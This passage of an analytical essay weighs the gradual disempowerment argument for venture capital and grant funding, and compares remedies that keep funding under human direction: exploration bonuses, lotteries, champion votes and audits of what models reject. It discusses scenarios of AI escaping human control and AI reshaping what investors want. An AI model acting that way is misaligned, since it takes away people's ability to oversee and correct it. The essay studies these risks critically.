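People might also lose the skills they need to take decisions back. According to *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Sahoo (2026) describes this process in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Institutions delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than people, and people's abilities then decline, which makes it increasingly hard for them to resist. Dell'Acqua's experiment offers some support, since recruiters who believed their AI was very accurate made less effort, but less effort over an afternoon doesn't show that they lost skill. Testing for that would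 require following investors for years, including junior staff who had never screened companies without AI.

How easily a funder could go back to doing the work by hand depends on how much it has delegated. If MIT Solve switched off its tool, one person could read all 2,900 applications in about five weeks of full-time work. Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August 2026, and checking them by hand at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 people working full time. The company could still stop the agents, and OpenAI did stop some of its own work for days at a time in 2026, but people couldn't do the agents' work nearly as fast. The fifth premise is therefore much more plausible for AI research than for venture capital, where most firms could go back to choosing by hand within months.

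### Well-aligned AI might give people more control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. It argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so an AI system that truly served them might handle hard problems better and increase their effective control. This is plausible for pension savers, who now have almost no influence over startups. An AI adviser that knew a saver wanted cheap clean energy, and could check what each venture fund had backed, would give that saver more influence than most savers have ever had.

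One of the paper's defenders replied in the comments by asking whom the AI would serve. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, leaving the state's human leaders to approve whatever the AI produced. The defender compared these leaders to the British monarch, in whose name the tax office still collects money. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, which looks more like a violent takeover than a slow loss of control.

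Whom an AI serves matters in venture capital too. A model that maximises a fund's profit is aligned with the fund, but not with the three engineers or the people living beside a startup's factory. Another reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that well-aligned AI may perform worse, in which case competition would keep companies from using it even after someone works out how to build it.

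The objection is a good one if people can check what the AI is doing. MIT Solve's experience in 2025 was discouraging, because its tool often gave wrong reasons even for correct rejections. Newer models may give better reasons, but a saver with no staff would be less able than MIT Solve to notice when the reasons were wrong.

### Can people respond as problems appear?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can wait, because a gradual loss of influence would give them years to study the problem, and they could use AI to help solve it. A sudden takeover might leave no time to react. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a type of corporation for AI agents. It responds to the worry that such corporations would hasten disempowerment partly by arguing that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

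Kulveit and colleagues reply that those powers would weaken too. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend some of that money lobbying for looser rules. If the state taxed AI to support people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on their labour and taxes. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a supportive commentary, adds that the process is gradual only by comparison with the usual takeover scenarios. It could still be too quick for venture capital investors to correct their mistakes in time, since a mistake that many models made in 2026 might not show up in returns until 2034.

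So far, people have responded well when they could see the harm. The organisations that lost their humanities grants knew at once, and a court ordered the government to reinstate the grants. Founders usually don't know that a model rejected them, and the public doesn't notice when a new battery never gets built. Waiting for problems to appear is therefore a better plan for cancelled grants than for startups that never got funding.

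### What owners can still control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would also keep their wealth, since they own the capital and could have AI systems invest it for them, much as venture capitalists do now. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument answered that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. But a further reply pointed out that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and so favour the people who are allowed to invest rather than machines.

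Limited partners set the goal, which is mostly profit, and their insistence on human sign-off shows that owners can limit delegation. But they typically commit money for about ten years and can't easily withdraw it early, so they mainly punish a venture firm by refusing to join its next fund. This could change how the firm behaves over a decade, but by then its model may have chosen a hundred companies.

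People can also own capital without controlling it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing wealth in an economy where machines do most of the work. A cash payment from the government gives people an income, but they control the underlying capital only through their votes in elections. Shares also give them votes in companies. The option that gives people the most control is a device that would let owners shut their machines down, much as workers can now go on strike. Trammell and Ho think it may be "too fatalistic" to expect people without useful work to lose everything, since rich countries already support many such people, especially the elderly. But most taxpayers expect to be old one day, and the owners of a fully automated economy might have no similar reason to support people whose work nobody needed.

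Other critics doubt that ownership would be secure. Kulveit (2026), in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, argues that property rights depend on a state that is able and willing to enforce them. Kulveit adds that AI might change what people want, as parents can change what a five-year-old wants. In that case, an investor who set the goal would not really be in control. Neotec's experiment gives a small hint of this, since persuasive wording made outside experts much more likely to change their scores. *Dos Capital* also doubts the assumption in economists' forecasts that people would still invest sensibly when AI was far more intelligent than they were.

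Even Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would fail to keep at least a small income forever. Ownership probably protects people's standard of living better than their influence, so relative disempowerment is the more plausible outcome.

### A few people could end up with the power

The power that most people lose might go to a few others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to make inequality grow continually, with the most patient and sophisticated investors gaining the most. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would entrench those who already have power and weaken society's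 reasons to care about everyone else.

Current evidence on funding fits this better than it fits a transfer of power to machines. A small number of investors already earn most of the profits in American venture capital, and a few large funds raise most of the new money. With the humanities grants, the head of the agency lost power to other officials.

The paper's defenders reply that the powerful few might not stay in control. Each might accept a deal that made them rich for a hundred years and let their AI act freely afterwards, and those who refused would have trouble keeping up with those who accepted. This is possible, but the evidence on funding neither supports nor undermines it. The few would also find it easier to coordinate than a whole society would.

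On Marginal Revolution, Cowen doubts that power will concentrate, because advanced models are cheap to copy and he expects many owners to keep one another in check. He also sees no reason for AI systems in China and America to collude against people. But the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on collusion. Kim and colleagues found that models from competing companies often make the same mistakes, so these models could neglect the same technologies without any agreement. In that case, having many owners would protect people less.

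### What would count for or against the argument

A commenter on LessWrong's *Gradual disempowerment* page criticises the paper for giving too few concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Each premise of the argument implies something researchers could look for in venture capital and grant-making.

| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People's decisions keep investment useful | Startups that models choose do more harm to customers or neighbours than equally profitable startups that people choose | No difference in harm over the life of several funds |
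| AI takes over spending decisions | Limited partners drop their sign-off rule, and models commit a tenth of venture money without a person's agreement | Models become clearly better, but limited partners keep the rule |
| Competition punishes oversight | Firms that keep human committees lose investors to similar firms that don't | Firms with careful oversight raise as much money as before |
| Funding drifts from what people want | Firms that adopt models put less money into the problems that people rank highest | These firms put more money into such problems |
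| The drift is hard to reverse | A funder tries to return to human selection and can't find people able to do it | Funders switch their models off for a season at a tolerable cost |

The fifth premise, in the last row, matters most because if it were true, people could discover that they disliked the results of delegation and still be unable to change them. The first four premises could all be true of a society that could still stop delegating, in which case delegation might be unwise but would not be permanent. The fifth is also the easiest to test, because a funder could switch off its model for one round of applications and see what happened.

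## What could keep funding decisions under human direction, and at what cost?

A funder that dislikes its model's effects can keep using it but change what it rewards, set aside some money for people to allocate, or have people check what the model rejects. Governments can also set goals and limits that no fund would adopt alone. All these remedies have drawbacks, and a venture firm that earns less because of them may struggle to raise its next fund.

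### A bonus for uncertainty

Bonelli's explanation for the tilt toward familiar businesses was that models have too few past cases to tell good novel startups from bad ones. A standard model ranks each candidate by its best guess. The upper-confidence rule instead ranks candidates by how good they could plausibly be:

score = predicted chance of success + α × uncertainty of the prediction

The number α sets how much weight the funder puts on exploration, which means funding little-known options partly to learn about them. If uncertainty is the standard error, a measure of how far off the prediction could easily be, an α of 1.96 gives roughly the top of the 95% range of plausible values.

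Say a model predicts a 12% chance of success for a booking software company, with a standard error of 1 point, and 9% for the three engineers with the battery design, with a standard error of 4 points. A standard model would rank the software company higher. With the bonus, the scores are about 14 and 17, so the battery company ranks higher. If the investor backs several battery companies and most of them fail, the prediction for the next one might fall to 6% and its standard error to 2 points. It would then score about 10, and the investor would go back to software. But the investor would now have evidence about batteries that someone using a standard model might never have collected.

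The nearest real test comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview. The researchers trained two models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had the models choose among later applicants. One model ranked applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus to that prediction, which was larger for people whose backgrounds were unusual in the company's records.

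| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Share who were Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Model with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The bonus lowered hiring success by five percentage points, but the model that used it still had almost three times the recruiters' success rate. It also selected many people whom the standard model would have left out.

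The company never used either model, so the researchers had to estimate how rejected applicants would have done from the results of similar applicants who got interviews. These estimates would make the models look better than they were if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data missed. But the company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters noticed few such weaknesses.

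Venture capital would be a harder setting. An employer learns within months whether it wants to hire someone, while a fund may wait a decade to learn whether a startup was a good investment. Even in the hiring data, Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned over 16 months. The model with the bonus learned faster only in simulations where the researchers made one group of applicants steadily better. A fund's rivals could also see which of its unusual startups succeeded without having paid for the failures. The bonus rewards anything unusual in the records, so a founder from a rarely seen university could gain as much as one with a new battery chemistry.

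### Reserved money and a single champion

A fund could instead set aside a fixed share of its money for novel projects. In the earlier example of a $100 million fund, suppose that familiar startups return 1.35 times the investment on average and novel ones 1.2 times. Putting $20 million into twenty novel startups would lower the fund's expected proceeds only slightly, from $135 million to $132 million. But all twenty will probably fail, and the fund would then typically get back only $108 million, which its partners would have trouble explaining to their limited partners. A pension fund that invested in twenty such funds would get a return much closer to the average, so it could afford the policy more easily than any one of them.

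When the funder spends the reserve also matters. Li and colleagues tested a standard model with a quota, which had to choose applicants from each ethnic group in proportion to the group's share of applicants. About 10% of its choices would have been hired, no better than the recruiters' choices. They think the quota did badly because it forced the model to fill places from each batch of 100 applicants, however weak the candidates were. A fund that had to back a novel startup every month might have the same problem, so it would do better to spread the money over several years.

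Austria's public research funder, FWF, has run 1000 Ideas, a separate programme for risky research, since 2019. It gives researchers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* summarises an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. About a quarter of the award holders said their projects had missed their original aims, and citation counts varied more between projects than under FWF's ordinary grants. A programme for risky research should produce that wider spread, but the spread is only worth having if the best projects make up for the failures, and the summary doesn't show whether they do.

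Funders can also protect unusual projects by letting one reviewer insist on funding them. If three reviewers score a proposal 10, 10 and 1, its average of 7 ranks below a proposal with three 8s, even though two reviewers thought it was outstanding. In the Danish Villum Foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process*, three panel members rate each anonymous application, but a reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. Feliciani (2026), in *Wildcard in the review panel*, calls such votes "golden tickets" and recommends them for promising work that a panel might overlook because it is risky or specialised.

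Fitzgerald and Ray (2025) tested the idea in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, using the records of an American startup accelerator that backed the startups with the highest average scores. They compared 48 startups that it backed but would have rejected if it had gone by each startup's highest single score with 63 that it rejected but would have backed under that rule. The 48 consensus choices were less likely to close and raised more later funding rounds, but there was some evidence that the 63 champions' choices included more very large successes.

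This comparison favours the consensus choices, because only they received the accelerator's money and help. That makes the champions' result on enormous successes more impressive, though it probably depends on very few of the 63 companies. Fitzgerald and Ray cite a survey in which most of the top 50 American venture firms said they would make an early investment if one partner strongly supported it. They suggest that well-known firms can better withstand the extra failures.

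Champions have their own biases. Judges who scored applications alone gave 8% to 11% higher scores to founders who shared their gender, ethnicity or schooling. This preference disappeared when judges jointly interviewed founders and discussed them before scoring, so letting partners champion a startup only after a group discussion would probably help. A champion also can't support a startup that a model removed before any partner saw it.

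### Drawing lots among good proposals

Reviewers often can't reliably separate proposals that are close in quality. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) compared a panel with reviewers who worked independently. The two groups gave similar weight to each criterion but chose different projects. Where a ranking is mostly noise, as Howell found near the cutoff for energy grants, a funder loses little by drawing lots. A lottery also stops small biases, whether a person's or a model's, from deciding who gets the money.

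Some funders use lotteries much more than others. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only when proposals are too close to separate, which happened with 9 of 278 proposals in one round, according to its *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*. The British Academy awards all its small research grants by lottery among applicants who pass a quality threshold, which about 60% do.

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation ran the most informative trial. From 2017, a jury chose the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round of a programme for risky research, and the foundation then drew the same number by lot from all eligible proposals. Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, reports that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications, and that the groups did not differ in patents. This is good evidence that the lottery didn't fill the programme with hopeless projects. But publication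 is a low standard, so the jury might still have been better at finding exceptional work.

Lotteries can change which kinds of research get funded. In Austria, where the last step can also be a lottery, Vingre reports that the lottery made awards depend less on researchers' past citations and more on signs of novelty. At the British Academy, researchers of Asian heritage went from 11% to 17% of awards and from 13% to 19% of applications, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The change in awards therefore seems to have come mostly from who applied.

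The number of applications per round also rose, from about 600 to more than 1,100. If the number of grants stays the same, each applicant's chance falls by almost half. The lottery may not have caused all of this growth, because applications to many research funders rose sharply over the same years. The British Academy says it needs more time to judge the research itself.

A lottery also helps funders that use models measure what their money achieved, as long as they track both winners and losers, because only luck separates the two groups. A funder's next model could then learn from a fairer comparison than one between startups an earlier model selected and those it rejected. But if a model also sets the quality threshold, the applicants it screens out never enter the lottery.

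### Making firms' rankings differ

Buying models from different developers reduces monoculture less than firms might hope, because those models often share mistakes. Adding some randomness may work better. If ten firms use the same ranking and each reads the top 50 applications, nobody reads the 51st. If each firm instead read the top 40 and drew ten more at random from the next hundred, there would be a 65% chance that at least one firm read it. The firms would give up very little, since few models can reliably tell the 45th-best startup from the 95th. A firm could also do this alone, and might profit by finding good companies that its rivals had ignored.

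### Checking what the model rejected

A log of rejections could record each startup's field and score, the model's reason, and the model version. This costs little because the software already has the information. Staff could then audit a sample, preferably before seeing the model's reasons, because such reasons swayed the screeners in MIT Solve's experiment.

Audits can catch common mistakes but usually miss rare ones. If a model rejects 50,000 startups a year and staff spend ten minutes on each of 300, the audit takes 50 hours. If they find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%, but that could still mean almost 500 wrong rejections. And if ten of the 50,000 would have become enormous, the sample has only about a 6% chance of including any of them.

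The log would help staff choose which applications to read. If it showed that the model had rejected 99% of battery companies but 90% of software companies, staff could read fifty of the battery applications to look for a pattern that explains the difference, and fifty might well be enough to reveal one.

A venture firm could also give its limited partners the audit results, along with an estimate of how many of its investments another ranking would have changed. The legal duties described earlier don't generally require this. Limited partners might ignore the information, since most of them mainly want profit. Too much detail could also help founders game the model. Disclosure would have more effect if several large pension funds demanded it from every firm they invested in, because no firm would then be at a disadvantage as the only one reporting its mistakes.

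### Public money with a stated goal

A venture fund with perfect audits would still steer money toward profit. Governments can pay for things people want but investors find unprofitable, such as a drug for a rare disease. The results of the Air Force's contests and the NIH's grants suggest that governments should state the problem and let applicants choose the method. Taxpayers bear the cost, and officials can choose a bad goal or keep funding it for too long.

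In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask how governments could steer innovation toward better-paid work. In their theory, an innovation is better for workers if it makes their labour more useful, and that benefit counts for more if the workers are poor. A government might therefore favour a tool that helps care assistants do more over a machine that replaces them. Such steering does more good where the social safety net works badly, because the government has no efficient way to compensate people who lose their jobs.

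They find that steering technology becomes more useful when machines begin to reduce the value of labour. As technology improves further, steering eventually becomes less useful because little paid work is left to protect, and the best policy shifts toward redistributing income. Any remaining steering should then aim increasingly at people's well-being instead of their productivity. On this theory, a public fund for job-creating technology could eventually lose its purpose, but a fund for treating rare diseases would not.

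### Ownership limits and taxes

Kulveit and colleagues propose stronger measures. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI systems from owning assets or taking part in markets, and tax AI-generated revenue. The tax would pay for redistribution and subsidise human participation in important industries. They also propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, which would cost less than their other proposals but wouldn't restrain anyone.

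Banning AI systems from owning assets would change little in venture capital today, because people or organisations own the funds even where a model chooses the investments, and a human owner could still follow a model's every recommendation. The ban could still be a useful precaution, because an owner can replace a model that invests badly, but there might be nobody with the right to replace one that owned the money. It would be hard to enforce if people could act as owners in name only.

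*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that a proportional tax on profits doesn't change a company's reason to automate. If a company would earn $10 million with human workers and $12 million with AI, a 25% tax leaves it with $7.5 million with workers and $9 million with AI, so it still chooses AI. A $3 million charge for automating would make human workers more profitable. By the same reasoning, a tax on venture profits wouldn't make partners rely less on their models, though it could pay for public research.

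The tax that Kulveit and colleagues propose could change such choices, because it would fall only on revenue from AI. But it would be hard to calculate. If a model finds a startup and two partners then spend three months investigating it, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the eventual return came from the AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites similar doubts about whether governments could define and administer a tax on robots. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses taxes on computing power and other capital, and predicts that without international cooperation, large technology companies would use tax havens to avoid them.

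Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps. The more a rule cuts into profits, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt such limits, the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least influence.

### What one fund can do alone

Nobody seems to have compared the returns of venture funds that use these remedies with those of similar funds that don't. The effects on returns in this table are therefore estimates based on the reasoning and evidence above.

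| Remedy | Likely effect on a fund's returns | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration bonus | Lower at first, possibly higher later | One fund with patient investors |
| Reserved budget | Slightly lower on average, but much lower in most cases | A public funder or large pension fund, more easily than one venture fund |
| Champion rule | More failures, perhaps more enormous successes | One well-established fund |
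| Lottery among close candidates | Almost none | One funder |
| Random places on the reading list | Almost none | One fund |
| Logs and audits | A small cost in staff time | One fund |
| Disclosure to limited partners | Small, with some loss of secrecy | One fund, but better by agreement |
| Mission funding | None for private funds | Governments |
| Ownership limits and AI taxes | Lower for every fund they cover | Governments, preferably together |

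The remedies a fund can most easily survive adopting when its competitors don't mostly help it notice its mistakes or reach a few more candidates. Moving a lot of money toward neglected technologies costs more. If a fund with 1% of the market reserved a fifth of its money for them, it would redirect only 0.2% of all venture investment, though that could matter to a field with almost no other investors.

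### When human selection is worse

The hiring study is also evidence against putting people back in charge of selection. Among the applicants who got interviews, those whom recruiters would have been most likely to choose were no more likely to be hired than the rest. If the company had used the standard model and then returned selection to its recruiters to preserve human judgement, it would have lost about two thirds of its successful interviews. Rejected applicants wouldn't necessarily have been considered more fairly, either.

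The same could be true of funding. If a model is better than a committee at finding batteries that work, customers will end up with worse batteries when the committee overrules it. People can still direct the process by choosing its goal and checking its results, without picking each company. Several of the remedies, including the exploration bonus and the lottery, don't depend on people being good at picking companies.

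But this argument is only as strong as its measure of success. Li and colleagues counted applicants as successful if the company hired them, which reflects the company's own judgment. They had job performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired, and in that small group the recruiters' preferences, if anything, predicted worse performance. The case for leaving a model alone is strongest when results arrive quickly and measure something people want, such as whether a clinical trial enrols its patients on time. It is much weaker for an untried battery design, where the model may have been trained on later fundraising and nobody will know for years whether it was right.
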